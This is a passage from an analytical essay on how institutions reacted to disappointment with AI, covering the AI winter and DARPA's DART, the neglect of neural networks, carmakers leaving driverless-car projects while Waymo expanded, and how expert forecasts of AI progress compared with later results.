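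The change of name makes the AI winter look more severe than it was. The Commerce Department found that sales by AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, and that 70% to 80% of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree. But four publicly traded vendors lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over six years. Investors therefore had good reason to leave the business even though use of AI was still growing.

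Patents on AI and related methods rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Part of the increase came from a change in the rules on patenting algorithms, but there would have been fewer applications if everyone had given up on AI.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Budgets and sales are indirect evidence of what people believed. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured attitudes more directly, using more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz picked out about 8,500 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to read each one. The readers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated its attitude to AI's future from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked particular hopes and fears.

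The share of articles that mentioned AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, so the newspaper mostly lost interest in AI in the late 1980s without turning against it.

The readers also marked complaints that AI was making too little progress. These complaints peaked as a share of AI articles in 1988 and then declined. They rose slightly in recent years, but many of the newer articles were about the old disappointments.

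The optimism ratings are a poor measure of whether writers believed in AI's capability, because they also cover its effects on society. An article predicting that robots will take everyone's jobs counts as pessimistic, though its writer must think the robots will work. The complaints about progress are a better measure of disbelief, but a less reliable one. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear even if only one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this method on articles about military uses of AI, 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern.

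The study also covers journalists, not officials. It supports the view that disappointment was widespread in 1988, but it can't show that this disappointment led anyone to cut a budget.

### Was the military left unready?

The Defense Department was by far the largest user of AI in the world in 1994, according to the Commerce Department, which suggests that the military had not stopped preparing for AI. Mechanics used expert systems to find faults in equipment when no specialist was available. Another program planned balanced loads for cargo aircraft and cut the time to prepare or change a plan from about a week to about an hour.

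The best-known example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move troops, vehicles and supplies to Saudi Arabia, and DART helped planners schedule and reschedule transport from Europe. It came out of a planning research programme that DARPA and the Air Force had begun in 1989, two years into the supposed winter. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) puts the programme's total funding at about $66 million up to 1998. One of the companies that built DART, ISX, had split off from Teknowledge, so some of the people DARPA had backed in the 1980s were still working on AI for the military.

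There is little evidence for the frequent claim that DART repaid everything the government had ever spent on AI research. The Commerce Department wrote in 1994 that DART had "reportedly" more than offset all the money DARPA had put into AI over thirty years, but gave no source or calculation. Tate, introducing a volume of papers from the programme that produced DART, cited the Commerce Department but left out "reportedly" and changed DARPA's spending to that of the whole US government. A widely used AI textbook later attributed the claim to DARPA, which had an obvious interest in it.

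DARPA spent $735 million on AI between 1984 and 1988 alone, and all federal agencies together spent more than $1 billion. To repay the investment in AI, DART would have had to save more than that in a few months by improving the schedule for one part of the deployment. This is not impossible in a war that cost about $61 billion, but supporting the claim would require comparing the actual cost of the moves with what they would have cost under the old planning methods. It is also unclear how much of DART's value came from AI and how much from having all the data in one place with good displays. DART was useful, and it is good evidence that the military kept working on AI, but the claim about repayment should not be used as evidence.

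The capabilities DARPA had given up on were also slow to arrive. No other country had a robot scout vehicle or a general-purpose expert system in the 1990s. Cars that could drive themselves long distances over rough ground appeared only in 2005, in a race DARPA organised. Doubts about the original targets of Strategic Computing therefore did the military little or no harm for at least fifteen years.

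Long-term research more plausibly suffered. When the Commerce Department surveyed 34 companies and 22 universities, more than half of each group said the American lead was shrinking and the country was already behind in some areas. Most respondents depended on government grants, so they had a reason to sound worried. Many pointed to Japan's success with fuzzy logic, a method for controlling machines such as washing machines and lifts. Fuzzy logic had little effect on later AI. The same study mentioned in passing that neural networks had been "long neglected".

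### The neglect of neural networks

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of its connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early kind, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1958 newspapers reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence, but it did none of these things.

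In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The usual example is simple enough to prove in a few lines. A perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights and answers yes if the total is above a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Suppose the machine should answer yes only when exactly one input is on. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. It must answer no when both inputs are off, so t cannot be less than 0. But when both are on, the total is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so any weights that meet these conditions make the machine answer yes when it should answer no.

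Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the answer fixes this. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the network answers yes if only the first unit responds. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the middle layer, and their "intuitive judgment" was that larger networks would lead nowhere. They called for research to test that judgment, but most readers took it as settled.

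Many researchers had left the approach before 1969, because perceptrons were not living up to the publicity and rule-based programs looked more promising, although Senator gives the common account that researchers largely abandoned it because of the book. The reaction to the book is still a good example of overcorrection, because a proof about one simple kind of network made people doubt all of them, much as officials treated ALPAC's narrow judgement as a verdict on machine translation as a whole.

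Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train a network's middle layers. The method works back from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. DARPA studied the field in 1987 and 1988, then started a neural network programme of about $33 million while it was ending its contracts for general-purpose expert systems.

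Researchers then lost interest in neural networks again. On the small datasets available in the 1990s, other statistical methods often did as well or better, required less trial and error, and had a clearer mathematical basis. In 2000 the organisers of a leading conference with "neural" in its name noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Researchers had some evidence for preferring the other methods, but they had tested neural networks only at a small scale.

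In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme under Hinton, by then in Toronto, for researchers who still believed in neural networks. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly spent on bringing them together. Hinton had left the United States in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in funding American AI research.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and theirs failed on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years most research on computer vision and speech had moved to neural networks.

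### Disbelief, data and hardware

The winning network was similar in design to one that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had used to read handwritten digits in 1989, 23 years earlier. People who refused to take the main ideas seriously may not be to blame for the whole delay.

Hardware explains much more of it. Krizhevsky trained the network for five or six days on two graphics processors with a combined peak of about 3 trillion calculations a second. The Strategic Computing plan's target was a machine that could do 1 billion a second by 1992. Even if that machine had used its capacity equally well, the same training would have taken nearly fifty years. A group fully committed to neural networks could not have produced the 2012 result in the early 1990s, even with DARPA's best computer.

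The data did not exist either. The network learned from 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, each labelled with the object it showed. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, after gathering pictures from the internet and paying thousands of people online to sort them. In 1990 there was no web to collect the pictures from and no easy way to hire the people.

By about 2005 there were plenty of photographs online, and graphics processors were becoming fast enough to be useful, though they were hard to program for this purpose until 2007. From then on, disbelief could have slowed progress. With more support, someone might have assembled the data and written the software sooner, and more researchers might have found the training improvements the 2012 network used, some of which needed no new hardware. By this estimate, disbelief delayed the breakthrough by perhaps three to five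 years, and missing hardware and data account for most of the remaining delay.

Those few years did the American government little identifiable harm. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published their method, other laboratories copied it within months, and in 2013 Google bought the company the three had set up. The Canadian programme shows that a funder can sustain a doubtful line of research for little money. At about half a million dollars a year, DARPA could have supported a similar group from 1988 to 2012 for $12 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on AI in 1988 alone.

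## Carmakers that left driverless cars, 2020 to 2026

Private companies spending their own money led the retreat from driverless cars, whereas governments decided what to cut in most of the earlier cases. Between 2020 and 2024, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen, Apple and General Motors (GM) each sold or closed their main driverless-car project. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, kept going, and by November 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat.

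Engineers grade automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when an alert sounds. At Level 4, the car needs no driver, but only in a set area or under set conditions. DARPA's road-following vehicle of the 1980s was an early attempt at Level 4, and most promises of the 2010s were also for Level 4.

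### What the companies promised

| Company | Promise | Delivered by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Selected families near Phoenix rode in test cars, mostly with a safety driver |
| Tesla | 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
| Uber | 2016, internal plan: 75,000 driverless cars by 2019 | A test fleet with safety drivers |
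| GM | 2017: a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Ford | 2016: a ride-hailing fleet without steering wheels in 2021 | A small Miami service with safety drivers |
| Lyft | 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Almost none |
| Waymo | 2018: up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million rides a day, by about 2022 | Several hundred cars in and around Phoenix and San Francisco |

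Some of these forecasts were about what the technology could do, and others were about how widely it would be used. Tesla's required one car to make one trip, while Lyft's required working technology, factories, permits and millions of willing passengers. GM also expected Cruise, the San Francisco company it bought in 2016, to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

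Waymo missed its target by as much as any other company, but it stayed in the business. Its half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day it had planned for 2022. A failed prediction alone therefore can't explain why the other companies left.

### Four exits

Uber left first, in December 2020, when it handed its self-driving unit, with about 1,200 employees, to the start-up Aurora and paid $400 million for 26% of Aurora. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that the unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors had privately urged Uber's chief executive to reconsider the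 project, and Uber was trying to make a profit in 2021. One of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, but the crash was not the immediate cause of the sale, since Uber resumed testing that December and kept the unit for two more years.

Uber had not given up on driverless cars either, since the agreement guaranteed that Aurora's vehicles would launch on Uber's network. The Next Web's *Uber didn’t sell its self-driving dream* (2020) called the sale astute because it outsourced the hard work. Two months before the sale, Uber's rival Waymo had opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, showing that driverless taxis could work, at least on wide, sunny streets.

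Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Volkswagen had contributed $1 billion in cash and a unit worth $1.6 billion, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. On Ford's earnings call that month (Ford, 2022), Jim Farley, the chief executive, estimated that the industry had spent more than $100 billion on Level 4 without finding a business model that was profitable at scale. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected that finding one would take at least five more years. He said Ford was not short of money, as it had $32 billion in cash. Doug Field, who ran technology development, thought talent was the scarce resource, and Ford wanted Argo's engineers to work on Level 2 and Level 3 systems that it could sell sooner.

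Ford's executives had lost some belief in the technology. Farley no longer expected a "sudden aha moment" and listed the breakthroughs that Level 4 still needed, including neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in complex cities. Courthouse News reported that Field thought the laser and radar sensors could not be made cheaply in large numbers. But Farley still believed Level 4 would arrive, and said Ford would not necessarily have to create it.

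Apple cancelled its car in February 2024, after working on it for ten years and reportedly spending more than $10 billion. It had never announced the project, so it had no public promise to break, and it gave no public reason for stopping. Reporters said Apple had scaled back its plans in stages, from a car with no steering wheel to one with ordinary driver assistance, and delayed the launch to 2028. These changes suggest disappointment with the technology, but a luxury electric car also looked like a poor business by 2024. Apple moved some of the team to generative AI, so it had hardly lost faith in AI as a whole.

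GM's exit began with an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere.

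GM kept funding Cruise at that point, and for more than a year its executives insisted that Cruise's robotaxis would soon return (Mathews, 2024). GM ended the funding in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion (Wessling, 2024). It cited the time and resources needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (GM, 2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

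GM's second reason, that the market had become competitive, is close to an acknowledgement that driverless cars work, because the competition came from Waymo's working cars. Waymo had expanded while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road, and the accident and suspension hurt GM mainly by delaying it a year.

Ford is the only one of these companies that gave doubts about the technology's timing as a main reason for leaving. Investors' doubts also mattered, because they made money harder to raise. Argo looked for new investors and found none in 2022, when shares in companies such as Aurora fell about 80%. A sharp rise in interest rates pushed down the shares of all kinds of unprofitable technology companies that year, so disappointment with driverless cars explains only part of the fall.

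### The company that stayed

Waymo, which grew out of a project that Google began in 2009, announces its ride numbers at irregular intervals. Most of the figures below come from Human Progress, Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Those for December 2025 and November 2026 come from Sacra, which researches private companies.

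| Date | Rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 10,000 | 2 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 4 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | 14 |

Waymo has continued to expand. It opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

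Waymo's rides have grown more slowly than its territory. In February, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo aimed to give a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Hubbard (2026) analysed California's published counts in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. Rides dipped in the summer, probably because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. From July to September, 47.9% of its miles in the state had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

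Waymo's safety results have held up as its mileage has grown. In a study of 7 million miles up to October 2023, its researchers found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Its latest figure is 82% fewer, over 270 million miles up to June 2026. These are the company's own comparisons and depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the estimates alone. Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three over 270 million miles, too few for a firm conclusion.

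Waymo's cars still depend on help from remote staff. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in three months at which staff helped a car, or about one every 200 miles.

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, on top of about $11 billion that Sacra lists from earlier rounds. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was then running at $355 million a year. Waymo is the largest of the ventures that Alphabet groups as "Other Bets", which together lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share of that loss.

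Ford appears to have been too pessimistic about how well driverless cars would drive, but so far roughly right about profits. Farley was waiting for neural networks that could drive better than people in complex cities, and a year later Waymo had evidence that its cars did so in San Francisco. Farley also wanted cheap sensors and small computers suitable for cars that Ford could sell to the public, and Waymo's vehicles have neither. Lawler's five years end in October 2027, and Waymo has yet to report a profit.

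Outsiders sometimes treat the poor returns as a measure of what the technology can do. In September 2023 O'Shaughnessy argued that AI was still far from matching human intelligence, and noted that self-driving investments had "yet to pay off". The investments had not paid off, but a month earlier California had allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

### Forecasts of the driverless share

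In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) to predict what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in cars with Level 4 or higher automation in 2027 and 2030. The share in late 2024 was about 0.27%. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland predicts 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%.

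In Mayland's forecast, 0.27% doubles every year, reaching 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. In the other forecast, it triples every year, reaching 7.3% after three. Mayland does not think the experts are wrong about AI. He compares driverless cars to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company has to build vehicles and satisfy regulators city by city.

Waymo's ride numbers so far support Mayland. Waymo gave 150,000 to 200,000 rides a week in the winter of 2024–25. If that was 0.27% of the market, and the market has stayed the same size, its current 500,000 rides a week are 0.7% to 0.9%. Reaching 7.3% by the end of 2027 would take at least 4 million rides a week. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars average about 125 rides each a week, so it would need more than 30,000 cars to provide that many alone. Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and others will provide some of the additional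 rides, but probably not most of them.

A small national share can still matter locally. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the analytics company Gridwise. The timing alone does not show that Waymo caused the drop.

### Why leaving can be right

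A company can judge a technology correctly and still be right to stop paying for it. Suppose that a carmaker must spend c a year for n years before its driverless cars are ready, and will then earn a yearly profit of P for good if it is among the winners. Let q be the probability that the technology works by then, w the chance that this carmaker is among the winners if it does, and r the yearly return its investors require. After discounting future money at the rate r, the project is worth continuing if

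qwP > c((1 + r)^n − 1)

Suppose the cost is $1 billion a year, about what GM expected to save, with eight years to go. The carmaker has a one in four chance of winning, and the profit would be $3 billion a year. If the carmaker is also certain the technology will work, q = 1 and the left side is $0.75 billion.

| Required return | Years to go | Right side (billions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
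| 7% | 8 | $0.72 | Continue |
| 10% | 8 | $1.14 | Stop |
| 7% | 9 | $0.84 | Stop |

Either a rise in the cost of capital from 7% to 10% or a one-year delay is enough to end the project, even though nobody doubts the technology. Ford's decision resembles the delay, because its executives still believed in Level 4 but expected it later.

A carmaker's chance of winning matters just as much. At a required return of 10%, this carmaker would need a 38% chance of winning to justify continuing. By December 2024 GM's robotaxis had been off the road for a year, while Waymo was giving well over 100,000 rides a week. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion that year, and GM made about $6 billion. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that building and running a robotaxi fleet would take "quite a bit of capital", as RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi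 Plans* (2024) reports. On these figures, GM's exit was defensible even for someone who expected robotaxis to spread quickly.

The formula leaves out two reasons to stay. It treats the whole cost as a single commitment, but a company can pay for one year at a time and stop if prospects worsen. It also ignores what happens to the existing business if rivals succeed. Ford and GM would still sell cars in a country with many robotaxis, at least for some years, but Uber could lose its main business to a company that needs no drivers. Uber's exit is therefore the hardest of the four to defend on these grounds, unless it could count on buying the technology from another company.

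### Coming back

In August 2026, Uber announced plans to spend about $10 billion over several years to put 120,000 driverless vehicles on its network, all using other companies' technology (TechSpot, *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities*, 2026). It is also investing $500 million in Nuro, which develops driverless systems (Carscoops, *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*, 2026).

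Most of the $10 billion Uber plans to spend on its return to driverless cars will probably pay for the cars, since the plan works out at about $83,000 per vehicle. Uber would have had to buy cars even if it had developed its own software, so comparing the full $10 billion with the less than $3 billion it saved by not running its old unit from 2021 to mid-2026 probably overstates the price of coming back. Dependence on suppliers may be a bigger problem. Waymo offers rides through Uber in a few cities but sells them through its own app in most, and Uber's shares fell 13% in the first seven months of 2026 as some investors worried about robotaxis.

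GM began returning to driverless cars within eight months of leaving. In August 2025 it was trying to rehire former Cruise employees to develop a driverless car for private owners, according to Claims Journal's *GM Plans Renewed Driverless-Car Push After Cruise Debacle* (2025). It later made Rashed Haq, a former Cruise executive, its vice president of autonomous driving. Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora, the company that took over Uber's unit, leads the effort. GM plans to sell an electric Cadillac with Level 3 highway driving in 2028. In October 2026 it added large pickups and SUVs to the plan without giving a date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

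Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, reports that Anderson expects GM's private cars to eventually be able to drive everywhere a robotaxi can. GM has not published the cost of the new programme. It kept many of Cruise's engineers and all of Cruise's software, so it did not have to start again, but less than a year after breaking up the team, it was reassembling part of it.

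After Argo closed, Volkswagen kept its plan for a driverless van service in Hamburg by 2025 and turned to the Israeli company Mobileye for the technology. In 2025 it was still testing vans there with safety drivers aboard.

Ford has not returned to Level 4. On the 2022 call, its executives expected to bring Level 3 to market with a new generation of electric cars between 2023 and 2025. Ford missed that window and now aims for 2028. It had justified closing Argo partly by predicting that Level 3 would earn money sooner, and that forecast also failed.

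## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2016 to 2026

Surveys and forecasting tournaments record people's beliefs directly, as dates and probabilities, whereas a company's decision to drop a project also depends on costs and rivals. Since 2016 researchers have collected thousands of these forecasts about AI, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare predictions with events. Governments consult the same kinds of expert, so if the experts underestimate AI progress, official expectations are probably too low as well. But a bad forecast doesn't prove that any institution was unprepared, because the forecasters don't set budgets.

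### How AI Impacts asks for dates

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who had found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's data, led the work. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted.

In the main question, respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and give a probability for each. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers,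 which gives a probability for every year, and then average the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That date can change a lot even when few respondents change their minds. Suppose half the respondents are sure the machines will arrive by 2035, and the other half are sure they won't arrive before 2100. The average probability then stays at 50% from 2035 to 2100, and if a few respondents switched sides, the quoted date could move by decades. Real answers are less polarised, but they vary widely.

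*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of all three rounds. Some respondents answered a similar question about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Event | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
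| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

From the 2022 round to the 2023 round, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the change of sample does not explain the shift. For the 32 particular tasks in both rounds, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average.

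The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the release of ChatGPT did. In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were asked for the probability within given periods put it 34 years away. Forecasts for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job were 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. A single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence, and a change between rounds is more informative because AI Impacts asked the same questions each time.

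An overcorrection is most likely to appear between 2016 and 2022, because many promises about driverless cars failed in those years. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in the first survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, as did the job of truck driver. But forecast dates should move somewhat later when the predicted event hasn't happened. In 2016 the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Davidson's rule for years without success would have moved that 10% date to about 2032 by the 2022 survey. The researchers moved it only to 2029, so on the main question they lost less confidence than the passage of time alone would have justified.

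### Milestones that have come due

Six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023) checked its forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. The respondents' answers implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The table gives the year in which the median respondent expected an even chance.

| Task | Even chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
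| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | early 2022 | No |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | Yes |
| Make a video from a photograph | 2026 | Yes |

The program Pluribus beat poker professionals in 2019, exactly when the researchers had forecast, and by 2021 OpenAI's Codex could turn written descriptions into simple Python programs, five years earlier than forecast. Levermore found that AI had generally progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

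Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, so as a group they were about right on the overall speed of progress.

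The researchers were less accurate about which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be feasible, would also have scored about 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding the forecasts worsened the researchers' score. Some of Levermore's verdicts also look harsh. For example, Levermore judged a good high-school essay to be still out of reach three months after ChatGPT appeared. Levermore estimated that between 7 and 15 tasks were feasible, and if the number was 15, the researchers were too pessimistic.

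The 2023 survey respondents were much too pessimistic about mathematics. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to take 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems fit for a top journal and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The same respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it did either of these things.

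### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had been settled by mid-2025.

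Four of the settled questions were about AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group gave to the actual outcome.

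| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Like the American missile forecasts of the 1960s, these four events weren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all four results at once, so the results amount to one large surprise. The experts had allowed for it much better than the superforecasters had. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

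Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

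Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The result is therefore weak evidence for extending AI trends in particular, but it does count against departing from a trend without a specific reason.

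The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose views of the distant future to trust, but they found almost no relation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The groups also differed on a question that the organisers will settle in 2030, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

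### The LEAP panel

The forecasts of driverless rides came from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected predictions roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute pays the experts $2,000 a year and asks them to explain each forecast in writing.

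In late 2025 a Forecasting Research Institute survey asked experts to predict the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey's close, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

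However, the score rests on very few problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any model had solved. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. A high score is also more likely to occur by luck when many models take the test. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but it probably underestimated AI's programming ability by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

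An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it on software tasks. When LEAP asked on 20 April 2026 for forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* noted that more than seven months of the year remained.

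The panel had expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. But the experts also gave it an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If it kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Even if it grew only by the same number of hours each year, it would get there in 2028. The experts must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, unless being asked for a year instead of a number of hours changed their answers, as a change of wording did in the AI Impacts surveys. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same question, and the public gave 2037.

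### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven math problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

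On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

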